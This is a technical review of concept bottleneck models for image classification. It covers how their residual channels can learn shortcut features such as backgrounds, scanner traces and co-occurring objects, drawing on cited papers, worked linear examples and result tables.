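# Shortcuts and spurious features in the residual channels of concept bottleneck models

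## What are residual channels and shortcuts?

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) first predicts human-named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then uses them to predict a label, such as the bird's species. Researchers build CBMs because a person can read the concepts and correct them. The named concepts rarely include everything that helps to predict the label, so many versions add a residual channel, which carries unnamed information from the input to the label alongside the concepts. This channel usually raises accuracy, but it can also carry shortcuts. These are features, such as the scenery behind the bird, that predict the label in the training data but stop predicting it when conditions change. A person who reads only the concepts will not see a shortcut in the residual channel.

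### Reading and correcting a concept bottleneck

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, took up an older idea and gave it its present name. Their model has two parts. A concept predictor c takes the input x, here a photograph, and returns a score for each concept. A label predictor g takes those scores, and nothing else, and returns the predicted label ŷ:

ŷ = g(c(x))

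Koh and colleagues used the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB) for bird classification. It has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts for attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Training requires both concept annotations and species labels, but at test time the model takes only the photograph. They compared three ways of training. In the independent version, the label predictor g learns from the true concepts. In the sequential version, g learns from the predictions of the concept predictor c. In the joint version, c and g learn together from a weighted sum of label error and concept error.

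Suppose the model labels a photograph of a raven "crow". A birdwatcher inspects the concepts and sees that the black wings and black beak are correct, but the size is given as medium when the bird is large. She changes the size to large, and g recomputes the label as "raven". Such a correction is called an intervention. The pair of birds comes from *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022). In the bird experiments of Koh and colleagues, each intervention corrected a whole group of related concepts, such as all the wing colours. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after several groups were corrected.

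### Why named concepts fall short

Concept completeness is the degree to which the named concepts suffice to predict the label. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of reducing completeness by cutting the bird concepts from 112 to 22. The accuracy of a CBM that passes on only yes-or-no concept values fell from 69.6% to 47.9%. On the reduced task, an ordinary network without concepts reached 64.8%, and the paper's own model, which adds 20 unnamed values to the 22 concepts, reached 68.2%.

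Missing concepts explain only part of that fall. A linear classifier given the true values of the 22 concepts scored 84.9%, so much of the bottleneck's error came from mispredicted concepts. A parallel test on animal photographs, which kept only 9 of 85 concepts, shows the effect of missing concepts more clearly. The true values of those nine concepts gave only 76.2% accuracy, while the model with a residual reached 91.8%, so its residual carried information the nine concepts lacked.

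In practice, expert concept lists have gaps even when nobody removes concepts on purpose. *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts* (Wang, Jabbour and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from chest X-rays. Most clinicians asked for the signs of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease would name over-inflated lungs but omit "saber-sheath trachea", a deformity of the windpipe that is relevant to the diagnosis and that an earlier model had learned to use. Even when experts know every relevant sign, labelling all of them may be too expensive. Wang and colleagues write C for the known concepts, which the model is given, and U for the unknown concepts, which are truly relevant to the label but which nobody has named for the model.

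A residual can help even when the concepts are complete. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) gives the example of a label that is true when exactly one of two concepts holds. The two concepts determine the label, but no linear label predictor can compute it from them alone. A residual can supply the missing combinations, such as "the first concept without the second", from which a linear predictor can compute the label.

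### How PCBM-h fits its residual

The hybrid post-hoc CBM, or PCBM-h, shows most plainly how a residual comes about. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, start from a network that has already been through training and proceed in this order:

1. They remove the network's final layer. For each input x, the rest of the network returns an embedding h(x), a list of numbers that summarises the image.
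2. They build a concept bank, the list of named concepts with a vector for each. For "stripes", they train a linear classifier to separate the embeddings of striped images from those of images without stripes. The vector v perpendicular to the classifier's boundary stands for the concept.
3. They score each concept by projecting the embedding onto its vector: cᵢ(x) = ⟨h(x), vᵢ⟩ / ‖vᵢ‖².
4. They fit a linear label predictor g to these scores. A penalty on the weights keeps the predictor sparse, so that a person can read which concepts matter for which label.
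5. They freeze the concept vectors and g, and fit a linear residual predictor r to the whole embedding.

With L for the loss, which measures how far a prediction lies from the true label y, the last step solves

minimise over r: average of L( g(c(x)) + r(h(x)), y )

Because g is now fixed, its concept weights are the same with and without the residual, and a user can drop r to see how the bottleneck performs alone. The net effect of a concept can still change, since r takes the full embedding as input, including the part used to compute the concept scores. The formula doesn't limit r or steer it towards unknown concepts, so r can use any information in the embedding that lowers the label error.

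| Data | Measure | Original model | Bottleneck | Bottleneck with residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects, 10 classes) | accuracy | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 |
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects, 100 classes) | accuracy | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| COCO-Stuff (objects in scenes) | mean average precision | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.768 |
| CUB (birds) | accuracy | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | AUROC | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
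| ISIC (skin lesions) | AUROC | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

(AUROC is the probability that the model scores a random malignant lesion above a random benign one; guessing gives 0.5.)

On CIFAR-100 the bottleneck lost 0.181 and the residual recovered 0.160 of it. On ISIC the residual recovered 0.065 of 0.085, but the size of that gain is uncertain because the result with the residual has a standard error of 0.056. The bottleneck lost little on CUB and HAM10000, and eight concepts were nearly enough for HAM10000. The loss also depends on the concept bank. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues replaced the 170 concepts for CIFAR-100 with 527 drawn from text descriptions, the score of the bottleneck alone rose to 0.600, leaving less for the residual to recover.

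PCBM-h is expected to come close to the original model, because g and r are both linear in the embedding and their sum can match any linear classifier on it. For the CIFAR and ISIC data, the "original model" is such a classifier. The table therefore shows how much accuracy the residual recovers, but not whether the recovery comes from unknown concepts, repairs to badly predicted concepts, or shortcuts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared predictions with and without r, and found that the residual changed the bottleneck's predictions where they were wrong and left its confident predictions alone. They warned that the residual may dominate when the concepts are insufficient. Their comparison tests the model's behaviour and does not identify the features that r uses.

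### Other forms of residual channel

The literature also calls the residual a side channel, sidechannel, sidepath or bypass. Debot and Marra fit the variants into one formula, in which z stands for the unnamed information:

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) · p(z | x) · p(y | c, z), summed over all values of c and z

A model with a residual channel computes concepts c and additional information z from the input, and uses both to predict the label. Designs differ in what z is and where it enters the model.

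Some residual channels add a term to the label score, as PCBM-h does. Wang and colleagues use the same additive structure, ŷ = g(c(x)) + r(x). They first fit a CBM, g(c(x)), and then train a second model, r(x), on what the CBM leaves unexplained. The second model need not be linear.

Some models add unnamed dimensions beside the concepts, so the label predictor receives one longer list, ŷ = g(c(x), z(x)), in which only the concepts c(x) have names. *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts* (Sawada and Nakamura, 2022) added 144 unnamed dimensions to the 112 bird concepts and lowered the species error from 0.199 to 0.177. With only 16 unnamed dimensions, the error was 0.183. The extra dimensions may not account for all of the improvement, because the model also computes a new weight for every concept on each photograph, and Debot and Marra count those weights as part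 of the side channel.

Marcou and colleagues also use the longer list, but they model concepts and unnamed values as one joint Gaussian distribution, so when a person corrects a concept, the unnamed values that correlate with it change too. Interventions improved accuracy with 20 unnamed values, but left it almost unchanged with 500 when training had no term penalising wrong labels after correction, even though the model still predicted its concepts about as well. Adding that term stopped the large residual from blocking the effect of corrections.

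**High-dimensional concept embeddings.** Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues replace each concept's single score with a vector. For concept i the network computes one vector for "present", vᵢ⁺, one for "absent", vᵢ⁻, and a probability pᵢ that the concept is present. It then mixes them:

vᵢ = pᵢ vᵢ⁺ + (1 − pᵢ) vᵢ⁻

If the model gives black wings a probability of 0.1 and the birdwatcher knows that the wings are black, she sets pᵢ to 1 and the label predictor receives vᵢ⁺ alone. But both vectors depend on the photograph, so two black-winged birds can have different "black wing" vectors, and the difference can hold information unrelated to wings. The residual here has no separate path that a user could remove.

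**A separate network for the samples that the concepts cannot explain.** Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models*, begin with an ordinary trained network f⁰. In round k a selector reads a sample's concepts and sends the sample either to an interpretable model gᵏ, which explains its prediction with a logical rule over concepts, or onwards to a residual network, which learns to approximate

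rᵏ = fᵏ⁻¹ − gᵏ

that is, whatever the previous network computed and the new rules do not reproduce. The residual network becomes the starting point for the next round. The rounds stop once the interpretable models cover at least 90% of the samples or the final residual's accuracy drops below 70%. In this design the residual is a matter of which photographs go where: some birds receive a full explanation in concepts, and the remaining ones receive none.

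Information outside the named concepts can also reach the label predictor without an added channel. Researchers call this leakage. For example, a score of 0.83 rather than 0.79 for "black wing" may encode something about the species beyond wing colour. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) write in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* that training a label predictor on such probabilities improves its label predictions but corrupts the concept predictions and makes interventions less effective.

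Even a CBM with no residual channel may use information other than its named concepts. In an extreme case, both parts of the CBM are linear. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that two linear steps in a row are equivalent to one, so the model can act as an ordinary linear classifier on the embedding, whatever its concepts are called. They gave such models random strings of letters as concepts and still obtained more than 85% accuracy on a 100-class image task.

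### Shortcuts and the tests that expose them

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that succeed on test data resembling the training data but fail on data that differ systematically from it. For example, a network that has learned to detect grass instead of cows classifies cows correctly in a pasture but fails when a cow is on a beach. Similarly, a pneumonia detector learned to recognise which hospital produced an X-ray, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions. It performed well on scans from hospitals in its training data but poorly on scans from new ones.

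*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) defines a spurious correlation as a link in the data between the label and a feature that is irrelevant to the intended task. A model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on that correlation. Some spurious correlations exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time near water. Others come from how people collected the data, for example if only the waterbird pictures have a photographer's signature. Which features count as irrelevant depends on the task. The background would be relevant for a model that sorts birds by habitat.

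Wang and colleagues use "shortcut" to mean the feature itself, which they write as S. In their example, patients with poor mobility more often have their knees X-rayed on a mobile scanner, so traces of the scanner predict severe arthritis. Like an unknown concept U, S has no name in the concept bank and helps to predict the label during training. The difference shows only when the scanner changes, because U still predicts the label but S no longer does.

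For this reason, researchers test models on a biased test set, where the shortcut still predicts the label as it did in training, and on a clean test set, where it does not. A model that relies on the shortcut scores well on the biased set and loses accuracy on the clean one.

Another measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst, usually one in which the shortcut misleads. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds data by pasting birds from CUB onto land or water backgrounds, mostly putting waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. Bird type and background together define four groups. Of 4,795 training images, only 56 showed waterbirds on land. A standard network fitted the training images of every group almost perfectly, but it reached 97.3% accuracy on average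 and only 60.0% on its worst group. The average stayed high because the failing group was rare. Computing worst-group accuracy requires background labels, so the measure can detect only shortcuts that someone already suspects.

### TravelingBirds: a bottleneck without a residual

Koh and colleagues tested whether a concept bottleneck protects against a background shortcut, using models without a residual channel. To make their dataset, TravelingBirds, they cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new scene. In the training images, each of the 200 species had its own randomly chosen type of place, so a black-billed cuckoo might always appear on a forest path. For the test they shuffled the assignment, and the cuckoo appeared in a coffee shop. This is a harsh version of a clean test set, because the background is associated with the wrong species instead of carrying no information.

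| Model | Species error, ordinary bird photographs | Species error, TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.175 | 0.627 |
| Joint CBM | 0.199 | 0.482 |
| Sequential CBM | 0.243 | 0.496 |
| Independent CBM | 0.240 | 0.482 |

The standard network made the fewest errors on ordinary photographs but the most on TravelingBirds, where its error rate was 13 to 15 percentage points higher than the bottlenecks'. The bottlenecks had relied less on the backgrounds, but they still misidentified nearly half the birds in TravelingBirds. Their average concept error was also higher there, at about 0.07 compared with about 0.03 on the ordinary photographs. The cut-and-paste images may be harder, but the concept predictions may also have included some information about the backgrounds.

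Koh and colleagues explain this by the way species share concepts. In training, each species appeared against one type of background, so the background predicted the species perfectly. But many species have black wings, and together they appeared against many types of background, so the wing itself was a more useful cue for the concept "black wing". This protection is only partial, because all birds of a species had the same concept annotations. A predictor that memorised every background could in principle have derived every concept that way, but it would have had to learn many unrelated backgrounds instead of one visible feature of the bird.

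The result therefore need not carry over to other concepts or other data. A concept found in only one species would correlate with the background as strongly as the species label does. In a task with two classes and two backgrounds, such as Waterbirds, a concept like webbed feet would mostly occur in front of water, even though many kinds of waterbird share it. Koh and colleagues caution that robustness depends on the choice of concepts and the kind of shift, and that they would not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to provide it.

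A residual channel lets a concept bottleneck model predict the species from the photograph without going through the concepts. It learns from the species label, which matches the background exactly in TravelingBirds, rather than from concepts that many species share. Koh and colleagues discussed adding such a channel when the concepts are incomplete. They warned that a person could no longer intervene cleanly to correct one concept, because the channel might be using the same concept implicitly. They suggested regularising the channel or training it with an adversarial loss to keep it from using the existing concepts. Neither remedy targets backgrounds, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues later found that deleting a spurious concept from the bottleneck helped less when the model had a residual channel.

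## Why would a residual channel learn a shortcut?

An unknown concept U and a shortcut S can both explain part of what the named concepts miss, and the training loss has no term that separates them. Whether a residual channel learns U, S or a mixture depends on how the features correlate in the training data and how easily the model can extract each one.

### The causal picture

Wang and colleagues describe the problem with a causal graph. The input X, such as a knee X-ray, has a relevant part, X*, and an irrelevant part, X′. Only changes to X* would change the label Y, here the severity of arthritis. X* contains the known concepts C, such as a bone spur, and the unknown concepts U. The shortcut S, here the type of scanner, alters only X′. S correlates with the concepts in the training data, but that correlation may not hold at another hospital.

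Their analysis rests on two assumptions. The first is that S does not affect C, so changing the scanner leaves the bone-spur concept unchanged. If the bone-spur detector has picked up traces of the scanner, even a CBM without a residual depends on the scanner. The second is that S does not help predict Y once C is known (Y ⊥ S | C). If that fails, a model that sees only C can lower its training error by adding S. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test either assumption without knowing what S is.

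### The windpipe and the pacemaker

Dropping the residual would remove the risk, but also U. The saber-sheath trachea, the windpipe deformity that most clinicians would leave off a concept list, is an example of what could be lost. It comes from *Combining chest X-rays and electronic health record (EHR) data using machine learning* (2021), in which Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues trained models to diagnose the cause of acute respiratory failure, using data from 1,618 patients at one hospital. The models had neither a concept bottleneck nor a residual channel.

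Jabbour and colleagues used heatmaps to mark the regions of an X-ray that most influenced a model's prediction. When the models correctly diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), the heatmaps appeared to centre on the windpipe, although clinical references for COPD do not emphasise X-ray findings. A saber-sheath trachea is a windpipe that is unusually narrow from side to side compared with its depth from front to back. The case report *Anesthetic Management of a Tracheal Deformity in an Elderly Patient* links this deformity to the chronic coughing and pressure changes of severe COPD, and mentions reports that clinicians under-recognise it. A bottleneck built from a typical clinician's list of concepts would have no way to use the deformity.

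The same study also found a likely shortcut. When diagnosing heart failure, the model focused on pacemakers, and Jabbour and colleagues warned that it might perform poorly on heart-failure patients without one. Both features helped predict the training labels, and neither would appear on an ordinary list of radiological signs.

Testing at a second hospital did not reveal the pacemaker shortcut. With labels from diagnosis codes and medication records at both sites, the image model's AUROC for heart failure was 0.79 at the first hospital and 0.81 at the second, perhaps because pacemakers predict heart failure equally well at both. The heatmaps show where a model is sensitive but not what it measures there, so the saber-sheath explanation is an interpretation.

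### A single fit to all the features

Wang and colleagues use a small linear example to show how a shortcut gets into a model that sees everything. The input consists of three numbers, X = [C, S, U], and the label is

Y = C + U

In training, S equals C on every sample, while U is unrelated to both. Least squares then has infinitely many perfect solutions:

Ŷ = (1 − t)C + tS + U, for any t

All of them have zero training error. The minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights, sets t = 0.5 and predicts 0.5C + 0.5S + U.

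Gradient descent starting from zero weights also reaches this solution. C and S have the same value on every training sample, so their weights receive the same update at every step and end up equal.

The fits come from Wang and colleagues, but the error figures here and in the examples below are illustrations, not results from their paper. Let every variable have mean 0 and variance 1. If S becomes independent of C at test time, the full model's prediction differs from the label by 0.5(C − S), and its mean squared error is 0.25 × (1 + 1) = 0.5. Even with half of C's weight on the shortcut, the full model does better than a model that uses C alone, which misses all of U and has an error of 1.

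### Fitting the concepts first

The order of training can remove the ambiguity. Wang and colleagues' two-stage method and PCBM-h both fit the concepts first and the residual second. In the example, the concept stage learns C, which leaves U for the residual to fit. S is unrelated to U, so it does not help the residual predict U, and the combined prediction is C + U.

Wang and colleagues prove this for any linear model with Y = aC + bU + ε, where ε is random noise with mean zero. They assume unlimited training data, a perfect correlation between C and S, and independence between U and S. The proof has three steps:

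1. Because S and C are perfectly correlated, U is independent of C as well.
2. The best prediction from C alone is therefore aC + b·E(U), where E(U) is the average of U.
3. The remainder is b(U − E(U)) + ε, which is independent of S. Fitting it recovers the weight b for U and gives S no weight.

The last step also needs a rule for choosing between equally good fits. When S = C, adding t(S − C) to the residual does not change any training prediction, so training error alone does not rule out a weight on S. Choosing the minimum-norm fit sets t to zero and completes the argument.

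### When the unknown concept correlates with the shortcut

Independence between U and S is a strong condition. Signs of one disease often occur together, so an unknown sign tends to correlate with the known signs and any shortcut that tracks them. Wang and colleagues point out that their two-stage method can then fail, as a small change to the example shows.

Let U = 0.5C + noise, with the noise independent of C and S, and keep S = C in training. The label is now 1.5C + noise. The concept stage has no access to U, so it learns 1.5C, which includes the part of U that C predicts. The remainder of the label is the noise, U − 0.5C.

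To reproduce that remainder, the residual gives U a weight of 1 and must then subtract 0.5C. C and S are identical in training, so the minimum-norm fit divides the subtraction between them, and the residual becomes

r = U − 0.25C − 0.25S

Adding this to the concept stage gives 1.25C − 0.25S + U. If S becomes independent of C, the error is 0.25(S − C), with a mean square of 0.0625 × 2 = 0.125. If U has unit variance, the noise has variance 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, which is the error of the concepts alone.

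| Model | Prediction | Error in training | Error when S is independent of C | Error when S = −C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts alone | 1.5C | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Single fit to C, S and U | 0.5C + 0.5S + U | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Concepts first, then residual | 1.25C − 0.25S + U | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

The two-stage residual contains a shortcut, but the model is still more accurate with this residual than with none, even when the shortcut reverses. An auditor who checked only whether the residual improves accuracy on clean data would therefore miss the shortcut. Comparing the model's error on biased and clean data would reveal it, because the error rises from 0 to 0.125.

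Both assumptions about C hold in this example, since C does not respond to S and S adds nothing to C in training. The residual channel learns the shortcut because S correlates with U. At the start of the second stage, S does not correlate with the remainder. It becomes useful only after the weight on U has grown and brought in an unwanted copy of 0.5C, which a negative weight on S helps to cancel.

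The two-stage model's advantage over the concepts alone depends on how strongly C and U correlate. If the correlation is β instead of 0.5, the error on clean data is β²/2 for the two-stage model and 1 − β² for the concepts alone, so the residual increases the error once β exceeds about 0.82. At β = 0.9, the errors are 0.405 and 0.19, because C already predicts most of U and the residual can add little.

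Wang and colleagues responded to this failure with a second method, which uses a penalty called EYE to discourage reliance on anything outside C.

Some designs make the independence condition hard to meet. In the residual model of Marcou and colleagues, a correction to a concept has to carry over to the unnamed values, so those values should depend on the concepts without copying them. The model also learns both parts together, so the two-stage proof does not cover it. If a shortcut correlates with the concepts in training, unnamed values that correlate with those concepts will probably correlate with the shortcut too.

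### When the unknown concept is hard to read

In the examples so far, the residual receives U as a clean number. A real network has to extract U from pixels and may do so badly. Suppose that C is unrelated to both U and S, that S has correlation 0.9 with U in training, and that the residual receives U with added noise of variance 1. The concept stage learns C correctly and leaves U as the remainder. The best linear fit to that remainder gives the noisy reading of U a weight of 0.16 and S a weight of 0.76.

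The training error is 0.16. When S becomes unrelated to U, the error rises to 1.30, which is worse than the 1.00 from using the concepts alone. Fitting the concepts first does not prevent this, because C has no overlap with S. More training data would not help, because S is the better predictor of U while the correlation lasts. This example violates the second assumption of Wang and colleagues, because S carries information about the label that C lacks.

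### Imperfect correlations and regularisation

C and S are rarely perfectly correlated. If S is not an exact linear combination of C and U, the linear problem has a single best solution, which gives S no weight. Wang and colleagues note that, with enough data, a two-stage model and an ordinary one both then find this solution. This result alone would suggest that shortcuts are a minor problem.

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, show why shortcuts persist. They study data with a core feature, which determines the label, and a spurious feature that correlates with it. Least squares without regularisation learns no dependence on the spurious feature, apart from chance error, but ridge regression, which penalises squared weights, does. They prove that, with enough data and some conditions on the features, the penalty that minimises error on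 data from the training distribution lies in a range where reliance on the spurious feature is positive and still increases with the penalty. Someone who tunes the penalty on validation data with the same correlation will therefore keep some of the shortcut.

In the earlier example, let C and S have a correlation of 0.9 in training, with U independent of both. Without a penalty, C gets a weight of 1 and S gets 0. With a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of squared weights, C gets 0.725 and S gets 0.225, because the penalty is smaller when the weight is split between two correlated features than when it is all on one.

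Removing the penalty does not solve the problem for larger models. Bombari and Mondelli found that two-layer networks kept the shortcut even with almost no regularisation. To explain this, they analysed a simpler model with very many fixed random features and proved that it behaves like ridge regression even when it has no explicit penalty. The strength of this hidden penalty depends on the activation function, the non-linear step that each unit applies.

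### Why networks learn easy features first

The studies below examine which features networks learn in ordinary training. None of these networks has a concept bottleneck or a residual channel, so the findings apply to residual channels only by analogy. The analogy is that a residual channel also learns from the label by gradient descent.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes how well a feature predicts the label from how available it is, or how readily a model uses it. In its experiments, the size, colour and spatial frequency of image backgrounds affected whether models relied on the background. Models could rely more on a highly available feature than on a more predictive one.

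The first linear example can include availability by treating it as scale. If S enters the model at three times the size of C, the minimum-norm fit gives S 90% of the credit instead of 50%. The error after the correlation breaks is then 1.62, compared with 1.00 for the concepts alone. Scale has this effect only because C and S are tied. Without the tie, rescaling S would not change the predictions of unregularised least squares. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier theory that agrees with this, in which availability bias is inevitable in networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, but absent from linear models.

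Availability also affects the speed of learning. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for a linear model in which the core feature always matches the label and the shortcut matches it with probability α. The shortcut dominates early learning when

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the shortcut and the core feature. The two sides are proportional to the first gradient steps on each feature. If the shortcut matches the label 95% of the time, it needs to be only about 11% stronger than the core feature to gain the lead.

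Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, link this speed to the make-up of the data. They break a network's output into components, each with an eigenvalue that sets how fast the network learns it. In their linear analysis, features shared by large clusters of training samples have larger eigenvalues. If 95% of waterbirds appear in front of water, the background defines such a cluster. They also show that large clusters keep more influence after training, provided samples vary within each cluster. Consistent with the theory, saliency maps from a two-layer convolutional network on Waterbirds highlighted the background for the components with large eigenvalues.

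A shortcut can also make the intended feature harder for a model to learn. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove this for a two-layer ReLU network. Each input is a string of plus and minus ones, and the label depends on whether the first two entries differ. Neither entry alone predicts the label, so the network has to learn the combination. The third entry is the shortcut, and it agrees with the label on almost every training sample.

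The weight on the shortcut grows exponentially at first. Once the network classifies most samples confidently, their gradients shrink, leaving little training signal for the combination. As the input grows longer, accuracy approaches 100% on samples where the shortcut agrees with the label and 0% where it disagrees. Without the shortcut, the same amount of data would be roughly enough to learn the combination. The proof requires the share of disagreeing samples to shrink towards zero. LaBonte and Muthukumar found preliminary evidence that, when this share is fixed, the network eventually learns the combination but also keeps the shortcut.

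A residual may face a similar contest when U is a subtle combination of visual features and S is a single obvious one.

### Effects of data and training method

More data can change which feature a network uses. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression. A predictor has a fixed cost, the bits needed to describe it, and a running cost for each label it predicts badly. A simple shortcut has a low fixed cost, so it is the cheaper choice on a small dataset. A complex but more accurate feature becomes cheaper once the dataset exceeds

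N = (extra bits to describe the complex feature) / (bits saved per sample)

Marty and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with a misleading colour and small watermarks. The dataset sizes at which networks switched features correlated at 0.976 with the predicted sizes. More data sometimes led networks to use a shortcut they had previously ignored. They ignored the watermarks on medium-sized datasets, because learning them meant memorising many patterns, but used them on large ones, where the watermarks predicted the label better than the digit did. By the same reasoning, a residual trained on a few hundred scans would tend towards simple shortcuts, and one trained on a very large archive could learn complex traces of each hospital.

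Results conflict on whether training in batches favours shortcuts. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, conclude that gradient descent on the full dataset favours shortcuts, while updates on small batches favour core features. In their experiments with coloured digits, smaller batches reduced shortcut bias and noise in the images increased that bias. LaBonte and Muthukumar also analyse training in batches but find that the shortcut dominates. The two analyses make different assumptions. Li and colleagues assume that separate subnetworks for the core feature and the shortcut have already formed, whereas LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse training from random initialisation, and their analysis requires large batches.

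The effect of the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, also varies. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared standard stochastic gradient descent with a newer optimiser, Muon, on digit images with one spurious pixel. Gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, and Muon did better when it was bright.

### What the linear analysis leaves open

Wang and colleagues call their linear results restrictive and treat them as a sanity check for more complex models. They point out that the last layer of a neural network is often linear. PCBM-h comes closest to this case because its residual is a linear predictor on a frozen embedding. But the proof assumes that C, S and U are separate inputs, whereas an embedding mixes them and may have lost part of U before the residual is fitted.

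Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, give reason to expect such losses. They trained pairs of networks side by side, one on clean images and one on images with a shortcut, and shared some blocks of layers between the two to measure how much each block contributed to the errors the shortcut caused. Across four architectures, no single block accounted for the whole effect. Early layers mainly encoded the shortcut, while deeper layers mainly lost core features useful on clean data.

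If the network that produces a PCBM-h's embedding learned from biased images, the embedding may therefore contain a strong trace of S and a weak one of U. This resembles the example with the noisy reading of U, where fitting the concepts first gave no protection against the shortcut. A residual with its own deep network can learn new features instead of relying on a frozen embedding. However, the consistency proof does not cover such a residual, and its training may follow the pattern that LaBonte and Muthukumar describe. We cannot determine from the linear theory how much of S a particular deep residual contains.

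## Which shortcuts have been found in residual channels?

No study appears to have examined a residual channel and identified a particular shortcut in it. The closest evidence is indirect. Yuksekgonul and colleagues deleted a misleading concept from the named part of a PCBM-h and measured how much the model improved. A smaller improvement with the residual than without it would suggest that the residual still carries the deleted information. Two other groups examined the contents of a residual, but they were not looking for shortcuts and reported none. The evidence on watermarks, rulers in skin images and hospital marks on X-rays comes from models without a residual channel.

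| Kind of shortcut | Evidence about a residual channel | Evidence from models without one |
|---|---|---|
| Co-occurring objects | Inferred from behaviour: deleting the object's concept helped less with a residual in one experiment, but about equally in another | The largest concept weights show the same co-occurrences |
| Backgrounds | Inspected on a few road images: an unnamed unit responded to signs, signals and cars | Standard networks and CBMs lose accuracy when backgrounds change |
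| Watermarks and hospital stamps | None found | Ordinary classifiers rely on them |
| Scale bars, plasters and red skin in skin images | None found | Single neurons in an ordinary classifier respond to them |
| Drains, wires and scanner traces in X-rays | None found | Ordinary classifiers and image-text models show signs of using them |

### Deleting a co-occurring object

Objects that often appear together can become shortcuts for one another. In the COCO-Stuff photographs, for example, wine glasses often appear with dining tables. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained post-hoc CBMs to recognise 20 objects with frequent companions, and the largest concept weights revealed the co-occurrences, so a person reading the bottleneck could notice them. Adding the residual raised the score on this task, but nobody analysed the source of the gain. The test photographs come from the same collection, so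 a residual that used the companions would also have scored well.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested whether a user could remove such a shortcut using MetaShift, a collection of photographs sorted by what else appears in them. They built ten scenarios, each with five classes, such as beach, computer, motorcycle, stove and table. In each scenario, the training photographs of one class all contained the same second item. In one scenario, every training photograph of a table contained a dog, while the test photographs showed tables with cats. The bottleneck used a bank of 170 visual concepts, including "dog".

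They compared three repairs:

- **Pruning** sets the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero.
- **Pruning and rescaling** also enlarges the remaining weights for "table", so that their total size stays the same. If the deleted weight was 2 and the others add up to 3, each of the others grows by a factor of 1 + 2/3.
- **Fine-tuning** trains the model further on photographs from the test conditions. It shows how much improvement is possible with data that the other two repairs do not need.

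| Model | Accuracy before editing | Gain from pruning | Gain from pruning and rescaling | Gain from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck alone | 0.656 | 0.029 | 0.093 | 0.202 |
| Bottleneck with residual | 0.657 | 0.017 | 0.058 | 0.190 |

Pruning and rescaling achieved almost half the gain of fine-tuning in the model without a residual, but less than a third in the model with one. Yuksekgonul and colleagues attribute the difference to "leftover information" about the spurious concept, which may remain in the residual after a user deletes the concept from the bottleneck.

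This explanation fits PCBM-h, because setting a weight in the label predictor g to zero does not change the residual predictor r. If the embedding contains traces of a dog, r can still use them to raise the score for "table". Koh and colleagues had described a related difficulty with concepts found in a trained network. Even when some combination of neurons predicts a concept well, it is unclear how to change the network's activations so that only this concept changes.

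The results for the individual scenarios make the explanation less certain. Pruning and rescaling helped the bottleneck alone more than the model with a residual in six of the ten scenarios, helped it less in three, and made no difference to either in one. The average gap between the two gains is 0.035, with a standard error of about 0.019 across scenarios. With about 50 test photographs per class, a gap of 0.035 is fewer than two photographs per scenario.

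Rescaling also seems to account for nearly all of the gap. For the bottleneck alone, the average gain from pruning is 0.019 according to the individual results, although the summary reports 0.029. The gain with a residual was 0.017, so on these figures, deleting the concept helped both models about equally until rescaling increased the remaining weights.

A residual could reduce the benefit of rescaling even if it contains no information about dogs. Both models share g, so rescaling adds the same amount to the score for "table" in each. But the residual also contributes to every class's score. If its contributions move the class scores further apart, the same addition will change fewer predictions.

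It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from removing the shortcut. Most of the individual accuracies are multiples of 0.02, or one photograph in 50, which suggests that they cover only the class with the companion. Raising every score for "table" would improve this accuracy even if the model also began to mistake other objects for tables.

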